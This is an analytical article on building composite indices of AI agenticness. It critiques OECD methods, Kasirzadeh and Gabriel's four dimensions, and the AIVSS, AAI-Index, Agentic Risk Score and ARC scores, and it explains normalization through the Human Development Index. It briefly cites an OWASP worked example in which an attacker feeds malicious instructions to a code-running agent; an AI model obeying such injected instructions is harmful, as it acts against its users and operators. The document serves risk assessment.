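# Building an index of AI agenticness: lessons from composite indicators

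## What a composite indicator is and what agenticness means

A composite indicator, or index, is one number that combines several measurements. For example, the United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head into a single score for each country. In the UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), Benin scores 0.515 for 2023 and Nepal 0.622, on a scale from 0 to 1.

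Agenticness is the degree to which an AI system acts autonomously, effectively and broadly in pursuit of complex goals. A Go-playing program, a chatbot and a driverless car are all agentic to some degree, but they differ in how autonomous, effective and broad they are. Several groups now combine these qualities into one number, called a composite indicator, much as the UNDP does for countries with its Human Development Index. This requires choosing how much weight to give each quality, and several choices are usually reasonable. The most important check on a ranking of AI systems is therefore how much it would change under other, equally defensible weights.

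### Building an index in ten steps

The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, wrote it with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. It is about ranking countries, but the procedure works for anything that can be measured in several ways.

The OECD defines a composite indicator as a single index compiled from individual indicators on the basis of an underlying model. The model is the important part. Gross domestic product also adds up unlike things, such as cars and haircuts, but it weights them by price, and economists have spent half a century on the theory behind it. Agenticness has no prices, so whoever builds an index of it must supply a theory of what to include and how to weight it.

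The ten steps run as follows.

1. Theoretical framework: define the thing to measure and the parts into which it divides.
2. Data selection: pick measurements that are sound, available and relevant to the definition.
3. Imputation of missing data: estimate the missing values, and how reliable each estimate is.
4. Multivariate analysis: check which measurements move together and whether the pattern fits the framework.
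5. Normalization: convert measurements in different units to a common scale.
6. Weighting and aggregation: decide how much each part counts and by what rule to combine the parts.
7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: recompute the index under other defensible choices and find out which of them move the results.
8. Back to the data: take the index apart again to see what drives each score.
9. Links to other variables: compare the index with other published measures.
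10. Visualization: present the results clearly and accurately.

Steps 1, 2 and 6 require the most judgement. The OECD calls getting the theoretical model right the main challenge, and wants the framework to follow from what is desirable to measure rather than from which data are available. For AI systems it is tempting to start from the available data, because benchmark scores are easy to collect and measures of, say, how much supervision a system needs are not. Data selection can also be quite subjective, since there may be no single definitive set of indicators. The OECD states plainly that weights are value judgements, whatever method produces them.

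Filling in missing data also requires judgement, because a statistician has to assume something about why the values are missing. No statistical test can establish whether a value is missing because of what it would have been. The OECD gives the example of high-income households that prefer not to report their income. A developer that withholds a bad test result would create the same kind of gap.

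In step 7, the builder finds out how much all these judgements affect the index, but this cannot make up for a poor framework. The OECD asks whether a robust index is therefore a sensible one, and answers "Certainly not".

### The case for and against a single number

The OECD argues that composite indicators summarise a complex reality for decision-makers, are easier to interpret than many separate indicators, and make it possible to track progress over time. Rankings based on them also bring a subject to the attention of politicians and the press, and help the public hold somebody accountable.

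The OECD lists several objections to composite indicators. A badly built index misleads people, and even a good one may invite simplistic conclusions. People with a policy to promote can misuse an index if it isn't clear how it was built. The total may hide a serious failing in one dimension (one of the broad properties that the index combines), and bad policy may follow if the builder ignores whatever is hard to measure. The choice of indicators and weights can also become a political dispute.

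Most of these objections apply only under certain conditions, which careful work can avoid. Publishing the method, for instance, makes it much harder to rig the result unnoticed. Careful work does not settle the dispute over weights. The OECD quotes a 2004 description of two schools of thought. Aggregators believe that a summary statistic captures something real and that a bottom line attracts the attention of the media and, through them, of policymakers. Non-aggregators would stop once a good set of indicators exists, because they regard the weighting as arbitrary. The two schools can agree about which indicators to collect and still disagree about whether to combine them at step 6.

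The OECD leaves the dispute open. It says that the lack of an objective way to set weights does not necessarily invalidate an index, as long as the whole process is transparent and the builder tests the model against a stated aim. This is reasonable but incomplete. Transparency lets readers see which arbitrary choice the builder made, but only the recomputation in step 7 can show whether another choice would have put a different system on top.

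### Four dimensions of agenticness

Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind work out step 1 for AI agents in some detail in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They compare seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science, published between 1995 and 2024, and draw out four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They find the first three in every definition. Generality is explicit in only some, but they include it because AI researchers have long cared about it. They grade each property from 0 to 5.

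Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. That direction usually comes from a "principal", the person or group on whose behalf the system acts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation. They explain goal complexity with a maze. A goal is more complex if reaching it takes more steps, involves more choices at each junction, or requires more things to happen in parallel. Balancing several objectives, or achieving one thing while preventing another, also adds complexity. A possible proxy for goal complexity is the length of the tasks a system can reliably complete, measured by the effort they would take a person. Generality is the range of roles and tasks a system performs well.

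| Grade | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Pursues no goal | Can perform no task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues a single goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as one game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a closely related set of tasks, such as board games |
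| 3 | Does most tasks alone; needs input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that call for different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal keeps oversight outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves | Works across the majority of human cognitive domains |
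| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Fulfils the entire suite of human cognitive tasks |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate efficacy, the ability to perceive and change an environment, on a more elaborate scale that combines how much control a system has with the kind of environment it operates in. A simulated environment has firm boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people who read its output and act on it. In a physical environment, it moves objects itself, and the consequences may be irreversible.

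| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Every entry in this matrix below the row of zeros is the sum of 1, 2 or 3 points for the degree of impact and 0, 1 or 2 points for the environment. Efficacy is therefore already a small composite indicator with its own weighting. Near-total control of a simulation scores 3, the same as slight control of the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concede that the relative weights of the three environments may need adjusting for different uses, and that speed, scale or reversibility might be worth including. Software that transfers money directly fits neither the "mediated" nor the "physical" column well, because it needs no human intermediary but touches no tangible object.

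### Other researchers, other dimensions

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues break agenticness into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. They treat generality as a separate concept, but their account of goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve, so agenticness still includes some breadth. They also separate agenticness from physical embodiment, noting that many digital systems are more agentic than most robots. The efficacy matrix, by contrast, adds two points for the same degree of control when a system moves from a simulation to the physical world.

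Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, sort the factors mentioned in existing definitions into three clusters rather than proposing a new definition. The clusters are environment and goals, user interface and supervision, and system design, which covers features such as tool use and planning routines. The OECD complains that too many indices mix inputs with outputs, as when an innovation index adds research spending to the number of new products. A planning routine is an input in that sense, so if an agenticness index is supposed to measure what systems do, counting both the routine and the behaviour it produces looks like a mistake.

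Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, sets minimum requirements for calling a system an agent. The system must have a measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps, and keep some representation of the state of things between interactions. Simple chatbots typically don't meet these requirements. Systems that do receive one of three levels on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time, with memory), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Bent also warns that the dimensions affect one another. For example, better memory makes it easier to learn and to handle a complicated environment.

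These choices come before any weighting and can matter as much as the weights, because leaving out a dimension gives it a weight of zero. Of these schemes, only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's treats generality as a separate dimension. An equal-weighted index based on their scheme would therefore give generality a quarter of the total weight, while the other schemes count it indirectly or hardly at all.

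### Four published profiles

A profile is a system's list of scores, one for each dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew up profiles for Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo; OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT-3.5, without any tools; Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to tools such as a web browser; and Waymo's self-driving car. They do not combine the scores into a total.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
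|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These are old systems, so the table doesn't show how agentic the AI of 2026 is, but it is a small published data set that is useful for worked examples. It already illustrates the problem of choosing dimensions and weights. Waymo scores at least as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on every dimension except generality, the one researchers disagree about. If the index leaves out generality, Waymo ranks higher whatever the weights, but if it includes generality, the order depends on how much weight generality gets.

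The grades are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own judgments of what each system can do, each with a short reason, and they say that choosing and validating proper metrics remains a significant undertaking. Another grader could fairly differ by a point or more. They give AlphaGo a 1 for efficacy because it can affect only the outcome of a game whose rules it cannot change. But they also say it has complete mastery of that limited environment, and a grader who counted this as comprehensive control of a simulation would give it a 3. They give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity because it responds sensibly to complicated requests. But grade 3 describes breaking a goal into subgoals, and they say ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the reasoning to break sufficiently complex requests into subtasks, so a strict grader might give it a 2.

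### What the index is for

According to the OECD, a composite indicator is justified by its fitness for the intended purpose and its acceptance by peers, and builders should state their objectives at the outset. An agenticness index could be used to compare systems, track them over the years, or decide which legal duties should apply to them. Weights that work well for one purpose may work poorly for another.

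An economist comparing AI systems to see which might replace workers would give more weight to generality and goal complexity, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect both with the substitution of human labour. An insurer worried about accidents would give more weight to efficacy. The two could rank the same systems in opposite orders without either making an error.

The case for a single total is weaker when it comes to duties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel tie different safeguards to different dimensions. High autonomy may call for continuous monitoring and a way to override the system, and action in the physical world may call for safety measures and impact assessments. Complex goals make it harder to verify that a system is doing what its principal wants, which calls for more advanced checking methods. Generality affects whether rules for one sector are enough. A system with the profile 4, 4, 1,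 1 and another with 1, 1, 4, 4 would have the same plain average but need almost entirely different rules. A regulator could still use a total to decide which systems deserve a closer look, but would want the profile printed next to it.

A high agenticness score is not necessarily good news in the way a high human development score is for a country. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that full autonomy is undesirable, because the principal loses control, unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are limited and robustly aligned with what people want. When a score also carries duties, a developer might want a high one in an advertisement and a low one in front of a regulator, and in both cases would have a motive to argue about the weights.

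When an index tracks change over time, the OECD accepts fixed weights if the aim is to follow how a given set of variables evolves, but says the weights should change if the aim is to define best practice or set priorities. If the weights do change, a rise in the index may come from the systems or from the formula, and the builder has to separate the two. AI agents can also change in ways that countries seldom do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can have a very different profile once somebody gives it tools, memory or a new place to work, and that it is not obvious when one agent has become a different agent. They favour regular reappraisal of each deployment, so an index should score the system as people actually run it, and that score can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

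## Scores of agenticness already proposed or in use

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew up profiles but did not reduce each one to a single result. Four other publications offer ways to do this. OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, released version 0.8 of AIVSS, its vulnerability scoring system for AI agents, in March 2026. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes an AAI-Index for autonomous AI. Its title refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can extract. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) defines an Agentic Risk Score for financial firms. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sets out rules for sorting an organisation's agents into three risk tiers.

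| Score | Components | Scale of each | Weights | Rule for combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS (OWASP) | 10 factors | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Equal | Sum, which then raises the severity score of a security flaw |
| AAI-Index (Chojecki) | 10 axes | 0 to 1 | 1 each, except 1.5 for self-revision and 0.5 for embodiment | Weighted geometric mean |
| Agentic Risk Score (Aldridge and Krawciw) | 4 dimensions | 1 to 3 | Each institution sets its own | Weighted arithmetic mean |
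| ARC (Liu and colleagues) | 12 dimensions | 1, 2 or 3 | Equal | Plain average, with the highest single rating also kept |

### What the scores count

Only Chojecki tries to measure how capable and autonomous a system is. The other three scores estimate risk, with agenticness as one input. None of the three has a component for how complex an agent's goals are or how many kinds of task it can do. That is sensible for a security team, since a single-purpose bot with full access to a database can do a lot of damage. But it means that a narrow system with broad permissions may get a high risk score.

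Autonomy is the only property that appears in all four scores, but its definition varies. For example, a coding agent might work for hours in a sandbox before a person approves the finished code. OWASP would give it 0.5 out of 1, because the agent acts alone only where nothing critical is at stake. Chojecki counts uninterrupted actions up to a cap, so the agent could score close to 1. Liu and colleagues would probably give it a 2 out of 3, their rating for an agent that acts while a human can step in.

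### Adding the ratings

AIVSS scores a security flaw in a particular agent, such as a weakness that lets an attacker slip instructions into its input. The assessor first rates the flaw on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale from 0 to 10, and then rates the agent on ten factors.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxes or non-critical work | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
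| Tools | Read-only or none | Can write, within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools |
| Natural language | Structured inputs only | Used for questions and retrieval | Prompts directly drive actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same output | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
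| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Identity | One fixed identity | Limited switching | Takes on roles freely |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex groups of agents |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or run code it writes |

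The ratings add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10. The formula uses this sum to close part of the gap between the flaw's CVSS score and 10:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP uses the CVSS severity bands: 9.0 and above is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and anything lower is low.

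In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker feeds malicious instructions to an agent that is open to the internet and can run code inside a company. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4 and the agent's factor sum is 9, so the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.52, and the final score is 9.9. All ten factors together can add less than 0.6 points to this flaw's score, but almost 7.7 points to a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1. OWASP mentions such a flaw rising to 7.1, which takes a factor sum of 6.5, and advises restricting the agent in such cases because patching the flaw would barely help.

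This behaviour is deliberate, because OWASP wants the ordinary severity of the flaw to be the baseline. But it makes two agents' AIVSS scores a poor guide to which is more agentic unless the flaws are equally severe. The mitigation factor can also outweigh everything else in the score. In the example, strong safeguards would lower the score from 9.9 (critical) to 6.6 (medium). OWASP calls the factor of 0.67 provisional, says it came from consensus among the framework's designers, and plans to calibrate it against real deployments.

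OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. They rank flaws, but the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. OWASP advises users to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. It also advises against averaging scores across flaws, because "averaging ordinal values produces a number that has no meaningful interpretation."

OWASP's caveat that its final scores are ordinal is also a good objection to its formula, which averages ten ordinal ratings. Averaging them assumes that the step from no memory to memory within a session matters exactly as much as the step from there to permanent memory, and that either matters exactly as much as letting an agent that only reads data start writing it. These assumptions may be tolerable, but OWASP's caveat covers only the final scores.

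In the sections that define the score, OWASP gives no reason for weighting the factors equally and does not report recalculating scores with other weights. One of its own tables, which lists the factors that matter most for each of ten security risks, points towards unequal weights. Autonomy is listed by name for six of the risks and persistence for two, yet a point for either factor adds the same amount to every score.

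In a December 2025 survey reported in an appendix, expert contributors ranked violations of access control as the most severe of the ten risks, closely followed by insecure interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. OWASP concludes that perceived severity depends mainly on autonomy, the limits on what an agent is authorised to do, and its connection to real-world systems, while other risks make the damage spread or last. If so, autonomy, tools and identity should probably count for more than features such as a natural-language interface.

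The survey cannot supply those weights, because its contributors ranked risks rather than factors. OWASP still takes it as support for a weighted score built from many factors, because the risks' average ratings differed by at most 31% of the possible range. This support is weak, since averages also bunch together when respondents disagree with one another. The survey's ranking also conflicts with OWASP's main list of the ten risks, which is supposed to run in descending order of expert-assessed severity. Goal manipulation comes last on that list but is among the top three in the survey.

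Aldridge and Krawciw also add up ratings, but they leave the weights open. They rate a system from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, blast radius (how far the damage could spread) and policy mutability (how often the system's decision rules change while it is running). The score is the sum of the four ratings, each multiplied by its weight:

score = w₁ × autonomy + w₂ × reversibility + w₃ × blast radius + w₄ × mutability

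The weights sum to 1, so the result also lies between 1 and 3. Aldridge and Krawciw propose 2.5 as a provisional threshold, above which a firm must monitor the system for drift and have a kill switch.

Letting each institution choose its weights makes some sense, because a payments company and a hedge fund face different risks. But it also lets a firm choose weights that keep its systems under 2.5, and a regulator could not compare two firms' scores for the same product. Aldridge and Krawciw give no method for choosing weights where they define the score. Their example tables show the four ratings, often as ranges, without a total.

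They do make one claim about the weights, but their own ratings don't support it. They write that a trading strategy that reads news through a language model needs mandatory controls under any weighting that gives "material weight" to blast radius or to dependence on outside vendors. Vendor dependence isn't one of the four dimensions. The strategy's highest possible ratings are 3 for blast radius and 2 for each of the others, so its score is at most 2 plus the weight on blast radius. The score can reach 2.5 only if blast radius gets at least half of the total weight.

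The reversibility scale has a more basic fault, because its direction changes from one example to the next. Aldridge and Krawciw give an agent that blocks suspected fraud a 1 because the harm to a wrongly refused customer cannot be undone, so a low number means irreversible harm. They give the hedge fund Situational Awareness a 2 to 3 because forced selling impaired its exit from its positions, which suggests that a high number means irreversible harm. Only the second reading works in a score where every rating adds to the risk. Correcting the fraud agent's 1 to a 3 would raise its equal-weighted score from 2.0–2.5 to 2.5–3.0.

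Human managers ran the hedge fund, and Aldridge and Krawciw cite reports that its assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks in 2026. They note that the fund would have looked safer than the news-reading strategy on a score built only from autonomy and mutability. This comparison is the closest they come to a robustness test, and it shows that the choice of dimensions matters. But it doesn't validate the full score, because with equal weights on all four dimensions the fund still gets at most 2.0, well short of the threshold.

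### Multiplying the scores

Chojecki wants to replace ratings with measurements, and defines a formula for each of the ten axes:

- Autonomy (A) is the number of actions an agent takes without interruption, up to a cap.
- Generality (G) is the share of task families in which it reaches a set quality.
- Planning (P) is the depth of the plans it completes.
- Memory (M) combines how slowly it forgets with how well it retrieves facts.
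- Tool economy (T) measures whether it finds and uses the tools it needs when their interfaces change.
- Self-revision (R) is the improvement that comes from changes the agent makes to itself.
- Sociality (S) is the gain from running several cooperating agents on the same budget.
- Embodiment (E) measures how reliably and safely a robot acts.
- World-model fidelity (W) is the accuracy of the probabilities the agent states.
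- Economic throughput (V here) is the number of good-enough tasks completed per dollar.

Economic throughput is an odd thing to include, because a developer who cut a system's price would raise its index without changing the system's behavior.

Normalization then puts each measurement on a scale from 0 to 1, using two fixed goalposts (Chojecki calls them anchors). The lower one is typically a strong baseline, such as a well-tuned single agent, and the upper one is typically the performance of an expert team. Anything at or below the baseline becomes 0. The weights in the main table add up to 10, so the index is

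(A × G × P × M × T × R^1.5 × S × E^0.5 × W × V)^(1/10)

The AAI-Index is the product of ten scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Chojecki presents this as a virtue because it penalises lopsided systems. Chojecki also defines levels that run from fixed automation (level 0) through "Agentic LLM" (level 1) and self-improving AI (level 2) to full artificial general intelligence (level 4). Levels 0 and 1 both require self-revision to be exactly zero, so every level 1 system has the same index as a script that repeats fixed steps. The index therefore misses a basic distinction for a measure of autonomy.

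Chojecki's own illustration hides the problem. It gives scores for four kinds of system, which Chojecki clearly labels as synthetic. The level 1 agent has a self-revision score of 0.00, so the formula gives an AAI-Index of 0, but the published value is 0.40. Rounding can't explain the difference, because a self-revision score of 0.004 would still give an index of only about 0.2. The two more advanced systems have no zero scores, but their published values of 0.47 and 0.59 don't match the formula either, which gives 0.44 and 0.55 with Chojecki's weights for software agents.

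The index also rises very steeply when a score first moves above zero. If the level 1 agent in the illustration raised its self-revision score from 0 to 0.01, its index would go from 0 to about 0.25. Chojecki measures self-improvement as the rise in the index per unit of resources spent, so a system that had only just begun to revise itself would seem to be making very large gains.

Chojecki gives no reason for weighting self-revision at 1.5 and embodiment at 0.5. The reasons may be that self-revision matters most to somebody interested in the path to superintelligence, and that most current agents have no body. Chojecki also gives separate weights for software and for robots. For software, embodiment drops to zero, and Chojecki says that its 0.5 is divided equally among planning, memory and tool economy, but each of the three rises by 0.25, a total of 0.75. This error has little effect on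 the scores because the formula divides by the total weight, but it suggests that nobody derived the weights from anything.

A second version of the index multiplies the result by a penalty for uneven profiles, which is the square root of the lowest score divided by the median score. This would lower the most advanced synthetic system's score from 0.55 to 0.44. The square root is another default without a stated reason.

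Chojecki usefully provides a checklist for anyone who applies the scale, asking them to compare the proposed weights with equal ones and report how sensitive the index is to the goalposts. Chojecki does neither, and has no real data for doing so, because the paper describes the benchmark tasks without releasing them and evaluates no actual agents. Changing the weights would affect the levels less than the index, because the levels depend mainly on separate minimum scores for each axis.

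### Letting the highest rating decide

Liu and colleagues take the opposite view from anyone who adds up ratings. They hold that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". Their twelve dimensions are:

- autonomy, decision scope, action authority and control over other agents;
- temporal coupling, meaning whether actions chain together or feed back into one another;
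- system reach, blast radius, persistence and reversibility;
- data sensitivity, aggregation risk (harm that builds up as information accumulates) and the paths by which data can leave.

An assessor rates each from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk). ARC then computes the plain average over the dimensions that apply and also records the highest single rating. The tiers follow from both:

- Tier 3 if any dimension has a 3, or if the agent works at the highest of five autonomy levels, where the user can only watch.
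- Tier 2 if the highest rating is 2, or if the average is at least 1.5. A middling autonomy level can also lift a borderline agent into this tier.
- Tier 1 if every rating is 1 and the average is below 1.5.

Tier 1 calls for basic controls such as audit logs, and Tier 3 for third-party validation, continuous monitoring and perhaps approval by the board.

Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the average rating never changes an agent's tier, although they say they keep it because it separates low risk from medium. The average can reach 1.5 only if at least one rating is a 2 or a 3, and that rating already puts the agent in Tier 2 or Tier 3.

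The choice of dimensions therefore matters much more in ARC than the equal weights in its average. Adding a dimension can raise an agent's highest rating but never lower it, so a longer list puts more agents in the upper tiers. Liu and colleagues work through seven typical profiles, and none is in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types reaches Tier 2, because it keeps some memory within a session and may see confidential code. Elsewhere in the paper, they expect such tools to be in Tier 1.

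A rule based on the highest rating also depends heavily on getting each rating right. The decision support system in the examples averages only 1.42, but a single 3 for handling regulated data puts it in Tier 3, as Liu and colleagues intend. The transaction agent is more troubling, because they describe such agents as carrying out purchases and payments but give the typical one a 1 for action authority, which their rubric reserves for read-only or advisory systems. The rubric gives full authority to execute transactions a 3, and that rating would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

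Liu and colleagues respond to the objection that ARC is too restrictive by arguing that stricter governance will lead to better innovation in the long run, but they offer no evidence. The case for the rule is stronger if its purpose is to assign safeguards, since a low rating for memory does not make a payment reversible. It would be a poor measure of agenticness, because three tiers lose most of the differences between systems. Liu and colleagues concede that assessors may reach different results, but they do not measure how much the results differ.

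### Stopping before the total

The 2025 AI Agent Index avoids these problems by not producing a total. Despite its name, it is a catalogue rather than a composite indicator, documenting 30 agents in 45 fields and leaving readers to decide which fields matter. This is the position of the OECD's non-aggregators. The drawback is that a reader who wants to know which agent is the most agentic still has to choose weights, and will probably do so informally. The catalogue does involve judgements about which agents and fields to include, but it has no formula that someone could change to move an agent up a ranking.

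Defining the four scores required many more choices. The table lists the main ones made without recomputing the results under an alternative.

| Score | Choice of components | Choice of weights | Choice of combining rule | Choice of cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS | Ten factors, with none for goal complexity or generality | Equal for every factor and every type of risk | Adds ordinal ratings; the factors count for less as the CVSS score rises | Severity bands from CVSS; mitigation factor no lower than 0.67 |
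| AAI-Index | Ten axes, including tasks per dollar | 1.5 for self-revision, 0.5 for embodiment, and other sets for software and robots | Geometric mean, so one zero makes the index zero | Goalposts for each axis; minimum scores for each level |
| Agentic Risk Score | Four dimensions, one with an inconsistent direction | Left to each institution, with no method for choosing | Weighted mean of ordinal ratings | 2.5 |
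| ARC | Twelve dimensions, three of them about data | Equal in an average that never affects the tier | The highest rating decides | Any 3 means Tier 3; any 2 means at least Tier 2 |

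## Putting different measurements on one scale

An index of agenticness might combine the length of task a system can finish, in minutes, with the share of task types it handles, in per cent, and a grade for autonomy from 0 to 5. If the builder added these directly, the minutes would dominate the total because they run into the hundreds. Normalization first converts all three to a common scale. It also determines how much a given improvement in each measurement raises the index.

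### Five methods and what they discard

| Method | Formula for a value x | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Position of x in the order | Who is ahead of whom | How far ahead |
| Z-score | (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation | Relative size of the gaps | The absolute level, since 0 means average for the group |
| Min–max | (x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) | Relative size of the gaps | The original unit, and the level too if the lowest and highest values come from the group itself |
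| Distance to a reference | x ÷ reference value | Ratios between systems | The original unit |
| Categories | A set score for each band of values | A rough order | All differences within a band |

The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean. The OECD also lists methods for business cycles, opinion surveys and yearly growth, which matter less here. It applies the main methods to average years of schooling in 23 countries, six of which appear below.

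| Country | Years | Rank (23 = most) | Z-score | Min–max | Share of the best | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.0 | 23 | 1.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Sweden | 11.4 | 19 | 1.14 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 60 |
| Finland | 10.0 | 15 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 60 |
| Spain | 7.3 | 4 | −1.46 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 40 |
| Italy | 7.2 | 3 | −1.52 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 20 |
| Singapore | 7.1 | 1 | −1.58 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0 |

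Categories distort these data the most. Spain has only 0.2 years more schooling than Singapore but gets 40 more points, while Sweden has 1.4 years more than Finland and gets the same score. Ranks also distort them, putting four places between Finland and Sweden and four between Sweden and the United States, although the first gap is more than twice as large in years. Z-scores and min–max keep the gaps in proportion, but min–max gives Singapore 0 because it has the lowest value in the sample, even though that value is 7.1 years.

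Extreme values cause trouble for both z-scores and min–max. With min–max, one outlier squeezes all the other values into a small part of the scale. The OECD describes one remedy, used in the Environmental Sustainability Index, of pulling the most extreme values in to the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. That would be a strange choice for AI systems, because the outlier is often the new frontier model that people most want to know about. Min–max also exaggerates differences between values that lie close together. If every model scored between 90 and 92 per cent on some benchmark, min–max would stretch those two points over the whole range from 0 to 1, and they would count as much as the full range of any other measurement.

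Dividing by a reference value works only if the measurement has a true zero. The OECD shows this with an invented index of temperature and humidity, in which each country's values are divided by the leader's. One country's score rises slightly from 2003 to 2004 with temperatures in Celsius, but falls slightly with the same temperatures in Fahrenheit. Min–max doesn't have this problem, because subtracting the lowest value removes the arbitrary zero. Minutes have a true zero, so either method would work for task length, but a developer's own 1-to-10 rating of its product probably has no true zero.

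The OECD adds that builders can skip normalization when all the indicators already share a standard, such as the percentage of firms that use a given technology. Most benchmark results are percentages, but they don't share a standard in this sense, because 80 per cent on an easy test is not the same achievement as 80 per cent on a hard one. If a builder averages the raw scores, the resulting scale depends on how difficult the tests are.

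### The goalposts of the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index uses min–max scaling with fixed goalposts rather than the values of the current lowest and highest countries. The UNDP calls the lower goalposts "natural zeros" and the upper ones "aspirational targets" (*Human Development Report 2025 technical notes*, 2025).

| Indicator | Lower | Upper | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | No country was below 20 in the 20th century; 85 is a realistic target for many |
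| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 | Societies can subsist without schools; 18 years is a master's degree in most countries |
| Mean years of schooling | 0 | 15 | 15 is the projected maximum for 2025 |
| Income per head | $100 | $75,000 | Very poor economies have much production that official data miss; the UNDP does not want income above $75,000 to raise the score |

Income is gross national income in 2021 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. These are the goalposts from the 2025 edition, which uses 2023 data. The UNDP published its next report on 1 December 2026, and a new edition can revise the goalposts.

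The upper goalposts work as caps. Nine countries, among them Norway, Singapore and Switzerland, had incomes above $75,000 in 2023, and the income above that level doesn't raise their scores. In the country table of the UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), Türkiye has 19.8 expected years of schooling, above the cap of 18. The formula gives Türkiye its published score of 0.853 with the cap and would give 0.871 without it.

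Before normalizing income, the UNDP takes its logarithm:

income index = (ln(income) − ln(100)) ÷ (ln(75,000) − ln(100))

On this scale, every doubling of income adds about 0.105, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $30,000 to $60,000. The UNDP uses the logarithm because income stands in for what people are able to do and be, and each extra dollar does less to expand that as income rises. Benin, with $3,806 per head, gets an income index of 0.550. Without the logarithm it would get 0.05, and its overall score would drop from 0.515 to about 0.23.

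The effect is large for richer countries too. Brunei and Kazakhstan tie at 0.837 in the 2025 table, although Brunei's income of $75,827 is more than twice Kazakhstan's $30,989. Without the logarithm, Kazakhstan would fall to about 0.65, which is "medium" rather than "very high" human development on the UNDP's present cut-offs. Brunei's score would not change, because its income is capped either way. The tie therefore depends on a judgement about what money is worth. The judgement is sensible, but someone who disagreed with it would get a quite different ranking.

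### What moving a goalpost does to scores and ranks

Raising the upper goalpost lowers scores even when nothing in the countries has changed. If the UNDP raised the income ceiling from $75,000 to $100,000, every country with an income below $75,000 would lose about 1.4 per cent of its score. A country at 0.805 would drop to 0.794, below the 0.800 threshold for the top category.

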